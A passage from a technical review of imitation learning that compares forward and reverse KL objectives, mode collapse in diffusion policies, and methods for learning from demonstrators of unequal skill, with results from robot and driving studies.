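| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 2 | 0% / 50% | 75% / 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 2 | 0% / 50% | 100% / 90% |
| Place shoe | 4 | 0% / 16.0% | 100% / 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code | 4 | 0% / 11.1% | 86.7% / 73.3% |

Matching made the policies use the neglected ways more often on every task, but success fell on five of the seven. The largest drop in simulation was on the QR code task, in which the robot rotates an object with either arm in either direction. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the recovered fourth way, which succeeded only 40% of the time. The percentages imply 45 runs per method, with six failures for the ordinary policy and twelve for the matched one. Three of the matched policy's failures were on the fourth way and five were on the third, which the ordinary policy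 had rarely tried. So both neglected ways contributed to the drop, and with so few runs some of it may be due to chance. The humanoid results come from a single training run for each task and method.

The method's loss needs no mode labels, but someone must still tell the modes apart to decide when matching should start. Training begins with random pairing and switches to matching once the policy reaches 60% on the task, provided every demonstrated way still appears in test runs. The results also depend on when this switch happens. On Push-T, matching from the start cut coverage to 90.3%, and switching at epoch 100 instead of epoch 50 raised the share of the dominant direction from 65% to 77%.

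The matching also ignores observations. If only left turns are possible in some situation, training mostly pairs that situation with noise on the left, but at run time the policy can draw noise from anywhere. The likelihood bound assumes that the noise is independent of the action, so matching also weakens the link to forward KL, even though it recovers modes. It is unknown whether either problem contributed to the lower success rates.

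### Asking the demonstrator again

Collapse may also come from sparse data. A flexible network can fit such data perfectly and still miss the demonstrators' disagreement, as with small driving logs. Pan and colleagues think this is why their flow policies kept to one side of the block on Push-T. They also think such networks switch abruptly from one action to another as the observation changes. When they gave generative policies an artificial problem with two behaviors in exactly the same state, the policies learned both.

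*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise. A flexible network that fully minimizes the denoising loss reproduces only the action chunks logged for each observation, and there is usually just one. The policy therefore usually has one mode per observation, even though the loss is mode-covering.

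Their remedy, vine sampling, is to ask the demonstrator k times in the same state and record every answer. To measure the effect, they use the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It obeys the triangle inequality, so for a given observation

W(policy, demonstrator) ≤ W(policy, recorded answers) + W(recorded answers, demonstrator)

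The first term on the right is small when the policy memorizes its data. The second term depends only on how well k answers represent the demonstrator, and on average it shrinks only if k grows. A memorizing policy can therefore get closer to the demonstrator only with more answers per observation.

In an artificial task, each observation had four separate ranges of valid actions. Chew Chia and colleagues kept the dataset at 1,000 observation-action pairs and compared 1, 10 and 100 actions per observation, which left 1,000, 100 and 10 different observations. When trained on one action per observation, the policy produced valid actions in only one range for each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped it find the others. When trained on 100 actions per observation, it spread its valid actions evenly over all four ranges.

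The policy trained on single answers was also less reliable on new observations. Fewer than 15 of its 1,000 sampled actions were valid in 58% of them, compared with under 1% for the other two policies. The valid ranges cover 40% of the span they lie in, so a single action chosen at random would miss about 60% of the time. In an unfamiliar state, a collapsed policy's actions are therefore either all valid or all invalid. The other two policies also lost their four separate ranges as observations got farther from the training data, but they spread their actions enough that some were nearly always valid.

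At 100,000 pairs, repeated answers no longer helped, and one answer per observation did as well as 100. The network now combined the answers from neighboring observations instead of memorizing. Chew Chia and colleagues place typical robot datasets in or near the sparse regime and leave open whether large pretrained robot models belong there too.

They also tested vine sampling on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. The demonstrator was a planning program that considers possible grasps in random order. In one example state, ten samples from the ordinary policy all approached the same grasp, while ten from the vine policy reached three of the four grasps. The difference mattered most when a program drew ten candidate action chunks, simulated each one and carried out the best. The vine policy gained much more from this search than the ordinary policy did, even when the ordinary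 policy was given 100 candidates.

Vine sampling needs a demonstrator who can act repeatedly from the same state. A planning program can do this, although for the truck task the extra actions took about 30 times as much computing time as ordinary collection. A person steering a robot can do it only if someone resets the scene before each repeat, and nobody can reset the scene for drivers on a public road.

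But sparse data alone doesn't explain the collapse on Push-T in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their exact denoiser drew on at least 174 expert chunks for the same starting observation, so the log contained both directions there. The starting position may make up so small a part of the log that the network mostly learns from later observations, where the observation alone nearly determines the action and the noise hardly matters. Training a policy on the starting position alone would test this, and if it still collapsed, sparse data could not be the reason.

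### A choice that depends on the seed

On Push-T, the collapsed agents turn the block in a direction that demonstrators used and finish the task about as well as the others. Someone with the entire dataset and the training code could predict that an agent would almost always turn the block the same way, but not which way. Reverse KL has the same problem when drivers are evenly split between two sides, but designers who use it know that the objective favors picking one. A designer who chose a diffusion policy to keep both directions would get the same behavior without intending it.

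If all 50 test runs of a finished policy go clockwise, the true share of counterclockwise runs is below about 6% with 95% confidence. But this result applies only to that policy and that starting position. Suppose a workshop puts a tray of glassware on the side its robot never uses. After engineers add demonstrations and retrain, the new policy may push the block toward the tray, even though nothing in the added data explains the change.

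A small change in the starting position could have the same effect, if Pan and colleagues are right that these networks switch abruptly between observations. In 1,000 trials on the Kitchen benchmark, they found that policies with no randomness varied the order of the subtasks about as much as flow policies did, which tests from a single starting position would not have shown.

Noise matching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The ten matched policies on Push-T used the dominant direction in 65% of runs on average, with a standard error of 7.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between policies. If every policy had been equally likely to choose either direction, chance variation over 50 runs per policy would have produced a standard deviation of only about 7 points. The seed therefore still affects which direction a matched policy prefers and how strongly.

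Zhang and colleagues used balanced demonstrations in all their experiments. If 80% of the demonstrations pushed the object in one direction, a diffusion policy that collapses to a single direction might follow the majority, as the reverse KL optimum usually does, or it might still pick the minority's direction under some seeds. Their results don't show which would happen.

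## Demonstrators of unequal skill

Both ways of turning the block on Push-T finish the task, so a policy that drops one of them loses little. But modes can also differ in quality. For example, a delivery company's log might contain careful, sloppy and reckless drivers, so it matters a lot which of them the agent copies.

### Three groups of drivers

Suppose that 70% of the recorded actions in a given situation are careful, 25% are sloppy and 5% are reckless, and that the three kinds are clearly distinct. A flexible policy fitted by forward KL reproduces these shares. If it chooses independently at each of 100 steps, it acts recklessly at least once in 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% of episodes. If it picks one style at the start and keeps it, as a policy with a hidden style code can, it acts recklessly in only 5% of episodes.

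Both agents take five reckless steps per episode on average. If harm grows in proportion to reckless steps, they are equally dangerous, but if a single reckless step can cause a crash, the agent that redraws is far worse. It also almost never completes a fully careful trip (the chance is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶), even if 70% of the recorded trips were careful from start to finish. A real policy would probably fall between the two agents, because a car that is already speeding is in a state that mostly reckless drivers visit, so even a policy without memory would tend to keep driving recklessly.

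If a policy can represent only one group, the rule from *CoDMD* gives a reverse KL of log(1/share) for copying a given group. The table lists this value for the original shares and for the reversed ones.

| Group the agent copies | 70% careful, 25% sloppy, 5% reckless | 5% careful, 25% sloppy, 70% reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.36 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Sloppy | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Reckless | 3.00 nats | 0.36 nats |

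The reverse KL agent imitates the largest group of demonstrators, whatever its skill. With the original shares, it is always careful and performs better than either forward KL agent. With the reversed shares, it is reckless in every episode, while a forward KL agent that keeps one style per episode is reckless in 70% of episodes and careful in 5%.

An agent that reproduces the shares performs like the average demonstrator, and one that copies the largest group performs like that group. Mode-seeking therefore helps when the largest group is better than the average and hurts when it is worse. Suppose a careful trip causes expected damage of 1, a sloppy trip 10 and a reckless trip 100. With the original shares, the average expected damage is 8.2, and copying the largest group lowers it to 1. With the reversed shares, the average is 72.6, and copying the largest group raises it to 100.

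A single-mode policy trained with reverse KL may imitate unskilled demonstrators even when most demonstrators are skilled, because the skilled ones may split among several modes. Suppose 60% of drivers are careful but split evenly among three ways of passing an obstacle, while the other 40% all squeeze past in the same reckless way. Copying one of the careful ways, which has a 20% share, gives a reverse KL of 1.61 nats, while copying the reckless way gives 0.92.

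Training can also stop at any of the three groups, because each is a local minimum of the reverse KL, like the two sides of the obstacle in the steering example. Physicists and statisticians face the same problem when they fit a simple distribution to a complicated one. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies it with two Gaussian clouds of unequal weight. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) shows that training can lose a cloud even when the fitted family contains the target distribution. It also shows that annealing, which starts with a high "temperature" to encourage exploration and then lowers it, prevents this if the schedule is suitable.

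But fixing the collapse in a flexible policy brings back the reckless driving, because the exact minimizer of reverse KL includes it. A policy that leaves out only the reckless group and keeps the other two in proportion has a reverse KL of log(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats. This penalty is small and the agent would be much safer, but minimizing reverse KL still favors including the reckless group.

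### Following the tallest peak

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, turn ordinary cloning into a mode-seeking method by repeating it with new weights. They first clone the demonstrations as usual. In each later round, they clone them again but weight every recorded action by the probability that the previous round's policy gives it, which shifts weight from rare actions to common ones. To steady the estimates, they split the demonstrations into five parts, train one policy on each and average the five policies.

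After n rounds, a policy free to choose any probabilities would be proportional to the demonstrators' density raised to the power n. If the actions of the three groups of drivers are equally spread out, five rounds give 99.4% careful actions, 0.6% sloppy and 0.0002% reckless. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one reckless action falls from 99.4% to about 0.02%, even if the policy redraws at every step. With the reversed shares, five rounds make 99.4% of actions reckless.

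Each round minimizes a forward KL, so the mode-seeking comes from the weights. Sasaki and Yamashina attribute it partly to "mode seeking properties of the forward KL divergence", although forward KL is usually called mode-covering.

They tested the method on four simulated walking robots, using a log of 50,000 state-action pairs in which a trained expert sometimes acted at random. The scores below are averages over the four robots, where 1 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

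| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| One cloned policy | 0.20 |
| Average of five cloned policies | 0.44 |
| Reweighting, one policy | 0.37 |
| Reweighting, average of five | 0.75 |

Averaging alone accounts for a large part of the gain, and the full method's results ranged from 0.36 on one robot to 1.06 on another. The full method needs 25 times the computation of cloning a single policy because it trains five policies over five rounds.

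In another test, the share of random actions ran from 5% to 100% across twenty sets of demonstrations, so slightly more than half of the actions were random. The method still matched the expert on three robots, while GAIL scored 0.11 or less. Good actions therefore don't have to be in the majority, because random actions spread thinly over the whole range and the expert's actions can still form the tallest peak of the distribution.

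The opposite can happen when the bad behavior is very regular. Suppose the careful drivers' accelerator positions have a spread of 0.3, while the reckless 5% press the pedal to the floor with a spread of 0.01. The height of a group's peak is proportional to its share divided by its spread, which is 2.3 for the careful drivers and 5 for the reckless ones. If the sloppy drivers are as spread out as the careful ones, five rounds of reweighting would raise the reckless share from 5% to about 60%.

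Reverse KL can lead to the same choice, as it did with the few very regular drivers who go left in the steering example. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge as a limitation that their method fits the bad behavior if that behavior forms the main peak. Their experimental results were worse when the expert's lapses always produced the same action, zero, than when they produced random actions.

*ABC* (adversarial behavioral cloning; Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier to look for the tallest peak in the demonstrators' action density. As in GAIL, the classifier learns to recognize the demonstrators' actions, but only in recorded states, so training needs no simulator. At first it compares the recorded actions with uniformly random ones. If p is the demonstrators' density for an action and u is the random density, a perfect classifier's output is p / (p + u), which rises with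 p. The policy then adjusts its action to raise this output, and later rounds add the policy's own actions to the comparison.

On a plane with two targets and 1,000 demonstrated trajectories to each, cloning scored 0.22 and ABC scored 758. When the demonstrations covered only one target, both methods scored between 751 and 779. Hudson and colleagues then trained a hopping robot on 200 expert trajectories, and again after adding 100 trajectories of random actions. The random data reduced cloning's average reward from 631 to 10 and ABC's from 622 to 527. Cloning failed because the random actions shifted the mean of its Gaussian policy. As the researchers point out, the random actions did not move the mode of the data, so this test favors any mode-seeking method. Hudson and colleagues leave open how ABC's learned loss relates to reverse KL.

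### Using recorded rewards

Rewards can distinguish careful drivers from reckless ones regardless of how many there are of each. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log that records a reward for every action. It usually adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, because the agent's value estimates for untried actions are unreliable. A common method, TD3+BC, uses the squared distance to the recorded action as the penalty, which pulls the agent toward the average of the recorded actions when the log contains several modes.

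Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*, replace that penalty with one derived from reverse KL. They also weaken it in states where the recorded actions vary widely, reasoning that the data there contain more information about which actions earn reward. They tested the method on three simulated robots, mixing data from a random policy with data from better ones. It scored an average of 62.0 over nine mixed datasets, compared with 49.4 for TD3+BC and 28.6 for plain cloning.

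It is doubtful whether reverse KL deserves the credit. For an agent's action μ, the new penalty is

(μ − a)² − (μ − (a₁ + a₂) / 2)²

where a is the recorded action and a₁ and a₂ are two actions drawn at random from the dataset. The second term is meant to push the agent away from the middle. Averaged over the data, however, the μ² terms cancel and leave 2μ(M − m) plus a constant, where m is the average recorded action in that state and M is the average over the whole dataset. This is a straight line in μ, with no low point at either mode. In the steering example with evenly split drivers, both averages are 0, so left, right and the middle all cost the same. If Cai and colleagues trained on the formula as they print it, the gain must come from something else, perhaps the weights that vary by state.

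Cai and colleagues' other comparisons don't favor reverse KL either. On the mixed data, BRAC, an older method with a reverse KL penalty, averaged 12.9, while CDC, which has a forward KL penalty, averaged 31.2. (CDC's developers call their penalty reverse KL, but Cai and colleagues point out that it is forward KL.) They suggest that BRAC does poorly because its penalty also rewards randomness in the agent's choices.

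Rewards didn't fully protect the agent from bad data. On the Walker robot, the new method scored 106.9 with expert data alone and 20.7 with random data added. On the other two robots, adding random data changed the score by about a point or less. Cai and colleagues conclude that the penalty should also depend on the quality of each data source, and leave that to future work. The recorded reward also has to measure the right thing, since a delivery company that rewards short trip times would rate its reckless drivers highest.

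### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Many logs record who gave each demonstration, even if nobody rated them. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues use these identities to estimate skill, in a method they call ILEED. They assume that all demonstrators imitate one ideal policy with varying success. If ρ is a demonstrator's expertise in a state and there are A possible actions, the probability of an action is

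ρ · (ideal policy's probability) + (1 − ρ) / A

A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the ideal policy, and one with an expertise of 0 acts at random. Training adjusts the policy and each demonstrator's expertise together to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. If every demonstrator has an expertise of 1, the method is ordinary behavioral cloning.

In the three-group example, suppose there are three possible actions and each driver always takes their own group's. Cloning reproduces the shares, with an average log-likelihood of −0.75. ILEED reaches −0.3 · log 3, or −0.33, by making the ideal policy always careful and treating everyone else as random. This is the best fit, and it removes both sloppy and reckless driving. With the reversed shares, the best fit makes reckless driving the ideal and treats the careful drivers as random. When bad demonstrators are consistent,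 the policy ILEED learns therefore depends on which group is largest, much as it does with reverse KL.

ILEED can find a skilled minority if the other demonstrators are close to random. In one test in a small gridworld with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators was competent, and the other nine followed the ideal policy only 1% of the time. ILEED earned a reward of 0.91, and cloning earned 0.18. But when all ten demonstrators were competent, ILEED still earned 0.94 and cloning 0.63, so part of ILEED's advantage does not depend on unequal skill.

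In a further test, each of three demonstrators was expert at a different one of three tasks and acted at random 90% of the time in the other two. ILEED scored 0.80, higher than the best demonstrator's 0.58, because it could learn each task from the demonstrator who was expert at it.

ILEED's gains were smaller on human data. Beliaev and colleagues had two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators each give 50 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. The table compares the success rates of ILEED and of cloning with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps.

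| Operators in the log | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Cloning and ILEED both did best with all six operators, where ILEED had no advantage. Removing the two worse operators reduced cloning's success rate by four points, although the runs varied by about as much. For this task, keeping the 100 extra demonstrations seems to have helped more than removing the worse operators. The evidence on filtering is mixed, since *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites the original study of this dataset as showing that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations can significantly improve policies.

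### Guessing who gave the demonstration

Real mistakes are often habitual, so they don't look random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows bad behavior to follow any policy, as long as all demonstrators share it. Each demonstrator's data is then a mixture of one good and one bad policy, in unknown proportions that differ between demonstrators.

Suppose driver A is careful in 90% of recorded actions and driver B in 10%, and both supply the same amount of data. Nine out of ten careful actions then come from A, and nine out of ten reckless ones come from B. A classifier trained to guess which driver took each action can therefore sort the actions into two kinds without any quality labels. To estimate each driver's proportion of careful actions, the method starts from random guesses, trains the classifier, counts how many of each driver's actions the classifier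 labels careful, and repeats. If the estimates end up nearly identical, the method starts again.

The data can't show which of the two kinds is good, because the log would be the same if A were the reckless driver. ILEED resolves this by assuming that bad actions are random. Pan, Lu and colleagues instead had an expert judge five state-action pairs, and found that one was usually enough. In a second stage, the agent practices in a simulator and is rewarded for actions that the classifier rates as good, while the classifier continues to learn.

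Both tests used six simulated demonstrators. Good data made up 10% to 90% of each demonstrator's log in one test and 5% to 15% in the other. The bad data came from an early version of the trained expert, so it was consistently mediocre. The table gives average rewards, with GAIL trained on only the good data as a reference.

| Robot, average share of good data | GAIL, all data | ILEED | *Imitating the Imperfect* | GAIL, good data only |
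|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 50% | 1387 | 1428 | 6085 | 5660 |
| Ant, 10% | 1440 | 1377 | 5932 | 5542 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 3036 | 1526 | 8751 | 9278 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 3163 | 3768 | 7335 | 9194 |
| Walker, 50% | 949 | 440 | 3959 | 3703 |
| Walker, 10% | 738 | 605 | 2962 | 3533 |

On Ant, GAIL and ILEED did little better than the early version of the expert that supplied the bad data, which earned 1,266. The new method came close to the reference even when only a tenth of the data was good, so it doesn't need most of the data to be good.

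However, the method does need other information. The researchers gave it the identities, the expert's answers, a simulator and the true share of good data. Small overestimates of this share greatly reduced the reward. On Ant, the reward fell from 5,932 to 3,663 when the share was raised from 10% to 15%, and from 6,085 to 4,109 when it was raised from 50% to 55%. Underestimates did much less harm, so guessing low would be safer.

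The demonstrations also fit the method's assumptions exactly, since the researchers built them by mixing two policies. The three groups of drivers would not fit, because the method has no third category for the sloppy ones. The classifier may rate every good action correctly, but Pan, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still concentrate on the highest-rated ones. Their proof that the method recovers the whole good policy assumes that this does not happen. If careful drivers pass on both sides, for example, the agent might learn to pass on only one.

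In the same experiments, Pan, Lu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested two older methods for imperfect demonstrations. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021) write in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* that their method needs neither extra labels nor strict assumptions about the noise. Pan, Lu and colleagues, however, say it assumes that most of the data are good, and it scored 102 on Ant when half were good. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, use GAIL's classifier to give better demonstrations more weight. Their method scored 1,744 on the same test, and Pan, Lu and colleagues attribute its weakness to instability in the classifier.

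### Information from outside the log

According to *SynIL* (2026), DemoDICE, ISWBC and DWBC start from a set of expert data that someone has separated from the rest, and learn mostly from that set while also using the other data. Good demonstrations therefore don't have to be the majority, so a small set of careful trips can guide learning even if most drivers are reckless. But someone has to choose the set, and any errors in it carry over to the agent.

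Newer work tries to measure the quality of demonstrations automatically. *SynIL* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) scores demonstrations by the smoothness of their trajectories, and reports that training on only the smooth ones worked better than using all of them. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a model on occasions when an operator fails and tries again. The model estimates how valuable each part of a demonstration is, and cloning then gives the mistakes less weight.

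Such measures can detect clumsiness whether clumsy operators are common or rare, but they can miss other kinds of bad behavior. For example, a driver who runs a red light at a steady speed produces a smooth trajectory with no retries.

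## Driving forecasts trained with both directions

A designer can also train on both KL directions at once. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, did this for forecasts of where a car will go next. Their model receives the car's recent path and an overhead map built from camera and laser data, and generates possible future paths. It minimizes

H(drivers, model) + β · H(model, estimate of drivers)

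where H(p, q) = −Σ p log q is the cross-entropy. The first term is the usual behavior-cloning loss. Rhinehart and colleagues compare it to recall in a classifier, because it rises when the model misses paths that drivers take. They compare the second term to precision, because it rises when the model generates paths that drivers would hardly ever take.

### Scoring a path that nobody drove

Computing the first term requires the model's probability for each recorded path. The model builds a path step by step, with each position equal to a predicted mean plus scaled Gaussian noise. A program can reverse these steps to find the noise that would have produced a recorded path, then use that noise to compute the path's probability. Each step is a single Gaussian, but its mean depends on the earlier steps, so a slight drift to the left can grow into a left turn.

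The second term requires the probability that drivers would take a path the model generated, which driving logs don't provide. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate estimate of the drivers' density and held it fixed while training the model. They deliberately kept the estimate simple, because one that was far too low in some region would heavily penalize good paths there.

One of the two versions tried places a wide Gaussian around the recorded path, which turns the second term into the squared distance between generated and recorded paths. This is a poor choice when drivers disagree. Squared distance favors the average of their paths, so the term meant to keep the car off the obstacle pulls the car into it.

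The other version divides the area around the car into a grid and trains a network to predict which cell the car will occupy at each moment. The result works like a cost map, with low values on the road and high values at visible obstacles. Because it scores each moment separately, it penalizes a path that jumps between two popular lanes no more than one that stays in its lane. Only the first term discourages such jumps.

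*End-to-End Trajectory Distribution Prediction Based on Occupancy Grid Maps* (2022), a successor to *R2P2*, also uses a symmetric cross-entropy with a grid as the density estimate, on the grounds that forecasters had favored diversity over realism.

### What the second term changed

Rhinehart and colleagues tested three models on KITTI, a public driving dataset, and on about three hours of driving they recorded in northern California. The linear model uses only the past path, the map model uses only the map, and the recurrent model uses both. In the table, coverage is the average log-probability that each model gives to recorded paths, and precision is the average log-probability that the density estimate gives to the paths each model generates. Higher is better for both.

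| Data and model | β | Coverage, without / with second term | Precision, without / with second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, linear | 0.1 | 64.0 / 61.6 | −144.5 / −134.1 |
| California, map | 0.1 | 54.6 / 53.9 | −142.5 / −132.8 |
| California, recurrent | 0.1 | 70.2 / 66.9 | −125.0 / −119.0 |
| KITTI, linear | 0.1 | 62.4 / 63.8 | −163.4 / −151.1 |
| KITTI, map | 0.1 | 64.7 / 62.8 | −139.2 / −126.9 |
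| KITTI, recurrent | 0.3 | 67.7 / 65.8 | −131.6 / −130.8 |

The second term improved precision in all six comparisons and reduced coverage in five. This is the expected trade-off, but each model was trained with only one nonzero weight on that term, so the results don't show how the trade-off changes as the weight grows.

Adding the second term also reduces coverage by more than the objective can justify. For the recurrent model on the California data, the combined objective (coverage plus 0.1 times precision) is 57.7 without the second term and 55.0 with it, so the model trained without the term did better. The same is true in four of the six comparisons. Some of the lost coverage must therefore come from training or overfitting rather than from the balance between the two terms.

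The precision score is also limited as evidence because it uses the same density estimate that the model was trained against. Pictures in the paper show fewer paths running into obstacles when β is above zero, but the comparison doesn't include collision counts.

As the steering example would predict, the squared-distance version reduced the mean squared distance between the recurrent model's paths and the recorded ones on the California data from 11.3 to 8.5, but precision barely changed, from −125.0 to −124.8, and coverage fell to 65.1.

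A version of GAIL did worse than the recurrent model on both measures, with coverage of 27.4 and precision of −221.5 on the California data. Rhinehart and colleagues raised these scores to 45.6 and −152.1 by letting gradients pass through the simulated path, so a large part of GAIL's deficit came from how it was optimized.

### The trade-off in the steering example

The following calculation, which is not from *R2P2*, uses the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side and a policy that is a single Gaussian. If the forward KL has weight 1 and the reverse KL has weight β, the total loss is 0.94 + 3.7β nats for averaging the two sides and 24.3 + 0.69β nats for copying one side. Copying one side therefore has the lower loss only when β is above about 7.8.

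*R2P2*'s second term is a cross-entropy, which equals the reverse KL plus the agent's entropy. It therefore also penalizes randomness, and because the wide Gaussian is more random, the break-even weight falls to about 5.

Those are only two of the possible policies. If training can choose any mean and spread, the best Gaussian moves away from the middle at a β of about 1.4 with *R2P2*'s objective, or 2.1 with the reverse KL, but it doesn't become a copy of one group. Just past a β of 1.4, it has a mean of about 0.83 and a spread of about 0.52, and about 26% of its actions hit the obstacle. At a β of 5, about 10% still do. The forward term keeps the spread wide because it heavily penalizes giving the other group's actions almost no probability.

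At a β of 0.1, which *R2P2* used in five of its six comparisons, the second term raises the share of this agent's actions that hit the obstacle from 38% to 42%. The best Gaussian stays centered, and its spread shrinks from 1.02 to 0.91 because the term also penalizes steering much farther out than any driver does.

A policy that can represent both groups avoids the problem. The weighted sum of the two KL divergences is itself an f-divergence, so a flexible enough policy minimizes it by matching the demonstrators exactly, whatever the weight. This isn't true of *R2P2*'s objective, because the entropy penalty favors common behavior over rare behavior. A policy free to choose any probabilities would minimize it with

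q(a) = p(a) / (λ − β log p(a))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a log that is 70% careful, 25% sloppy and 5% reckless, a β of 1 gives shares of about 85%, 13.5% and 1.4%, and a β of 0.1 gives 72%, 23% and 4%. With an accurate density estimate, then, the objective reduces reckless driving when it is rare and increases it when it is common.

### Several experts instead of one compromise

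Weighting the two directions asks one policy to make a compromise. A mixture of experts divides the work among several simple policies:

q(a | s) = Σ_z g(z | s) · q_z(a | s)

Here q_z is expert z, usually a Gaussian, and g is a gate that gives the probability of choosing each expert in state s. If each expert fits one mode by minimizing reverse KL, no expert has to average across modes, and together they can still cover all of them.

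The reverse KL of a mixture doesn't split neatly into one loss per expert, because the log of a sum links all of them. Becker, Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Expected Information Maximization*, use an upper bound that does split. Leaving out the gate's own term, the loss for expert z is

E_{q_z}[log q_z(a|s) − log p(a|s) − log r_z(a, s)]

where r_z(a, s) is the probability that action a came from expert z and not another expert, according to the previous version of the mixture. The first two terms are the expert's own reverse KL. The third penalizes actions that other experts already produce. If two experts both copy the right-hand drivers, r_z is one half and each expert's loss rises by log 2. If they copy opposite sides, the penalty is close to zero and the mixture matches the drivers.

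The penalty keeps experts apart but doesn't move them toward missing modes. Two experts that start on the right can lower their losses by splitting the right-hand drivers between them, and nothing in the objective pushes either one across the gap. Using more experts makes a missed mode less likely. If each expert ended up on a random side, all of them would be on the same side half the time with two experts but only 0.8% of the time with eight. The gate can then correct an uneven division, for example by assigning half the probability to a single expert on the left.

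Becker and colleagues also needed the drivers' density p, and had only samples. They train a classifier to tell recorded actions from the current mixture's, which gives an estimate of log(q_old / p), where q_old is the current mixture. Unlike the adversarial methods, they then minimize

E_q[log(q_old / p)] + KL(q || q_old)

When the classifier is perfect, this sum equals KL(q || p). Suppose an agent goes left 80% of the time and the drivers go left half the time. Minimizing only the first term would make the agent always go right, the same overshoot as in GAIL. Minimizing both terms would move it directly to an even split.

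On data from artificial mixtures, the method reached a lower reverse KL than *f-GAN* did, especially in high dimensions. Removing the second part hurt performance most in low dimensions, while errors in the classifier mattered more in high dimensions.

Becker and colleagues then compared their method with expectation-maximization (EM), the standard way to fit a mixture by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. In one task, paths had to go over or under each of three obstacles, which gives eight modes. With eight experts, EM still missed some modes, and some of its experts averaged over several modes. The reverse KL mixture found most of the modes. But eight experts should have been enough for either direction, so EM's failure was at least partly a training failure.

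On recorded traffic, EM fit the training data better than the reverse KL mixture. With many experts, however, EM overfitted, and the reverse KL mixture gave higher likelihood to unseen paths. The reverse KL mixture also placed fewer road users off the road in one dataset. In the other, it did so only after the classifier received a map of the road as an extra input. The approach allows the classifier to use such information even if the policy never sees it.

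### Letting each expert choose its data

Blessing, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Information Maximizing Curriculum*, avoid the classifier by giving each expert its own weighting of the log. Training alternates between two steps. The first weights each recorded action in proportion to

(expert's probability for the action)^(1/η)

and the second fits the expert to the weighted data by maximum likelihood. In the steering example, suppose an expert has a spread of 0.2 and a mean of 0.1, almost in the middle. With η = 1, a recorded action of +1 gets about 150 times the weight of one at −1, so the next fit moves to the right-hand drivers. A very large η makes the weights equal and brings back ordinary cloning.

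With several experts, an extra term lowers the weight of any action that another expert already covers. The method resembles Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting, except that the experts divide the data instead of all following the highest mode. Blessing and colleagues describe it as a reverse KL method, and it does leave out data that an expert can't fit. However, the reverse KL compares the weighted data with the expert, not the expert with the demonstrators, and each expert still trains by forward KL on the data it selects.

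They tested it with 50 experts. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to get past six obstacles. It could do this in 24 ways, and people had demonstrated each way four times. In another, the arm pushed two blocks into two zones in one of four sequences. The table gives the paper's entropy scores as the number of equally used ways that would have the same entropy.

| Policy | Obstacles: success | Obstacles: ways used (of 24) | Blocks: success | Blocks: ways used (of 4) |
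|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture fitted by EM | 68% | 17.6 | 46% | 2.7 |
| Diffusion | 72% | 7.6 | 52% | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder with a hidden code | 85% | 4.4 | 51% | 1.3 |
| Experts that choose their data | 86% | 19.2 | 52% | 2.5 |

On the obstacles, the new method succeeded as often as the autoencoder and used more than four times as many ways around them. The diffusion policy lost about two-thirds of the ways, a less severe collapse than on Push-T. On the blocks, the new method succeeded no more often than diffusion and used slightly fewer sequences than either diffusion or the EM mixture. The blocks are probably the harder test of covering modes, because the score there counts only variety from the same starting position.

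The clearest evidence for the idea comes from varying the number of experts. With one expert, the method ignored most of the obstacle data but often succeeded, while EM averaged the routes and failed. EM improved with more experts but still performed worse than the method.

### Using a diffusion policy as the demonstrator

Unlike a driving log, a trained diffusion policy gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which the log-density of an action rises fastest, for any action. Training an expert by reverse KL with gradients needs only the score, not the density itself. *Variational Distillation of Diffusion Policies into Mixture of Experts* (Zhou, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) uses this to turn a slow diffusion policy into a mixture of Gaussians that produces an action in one step. It fits each expert with the loss above, using the diffusion policy's score in place of the drivers'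 density.

Zhou and colleagues train the gate by forward KL on the original demonstrations, because a reverse-KL update would need the density. They argue that this leaves the optimum unchanged because a gate can represent any set of weights. That holds if the experts fit their modes equally well. But if two modes are equally common, and one expert fits its mode perfectly while the other has a misfit of 1 nat, reverse KL would give the well-fitted expert 73% of the probability, by the rule from *CoDMD*, while forward KL gives each expert half. The method is therefore mode-seeking within each expert but reproduces the demonstrators' shares across experts, including the share of any reckless group that has its own expert.

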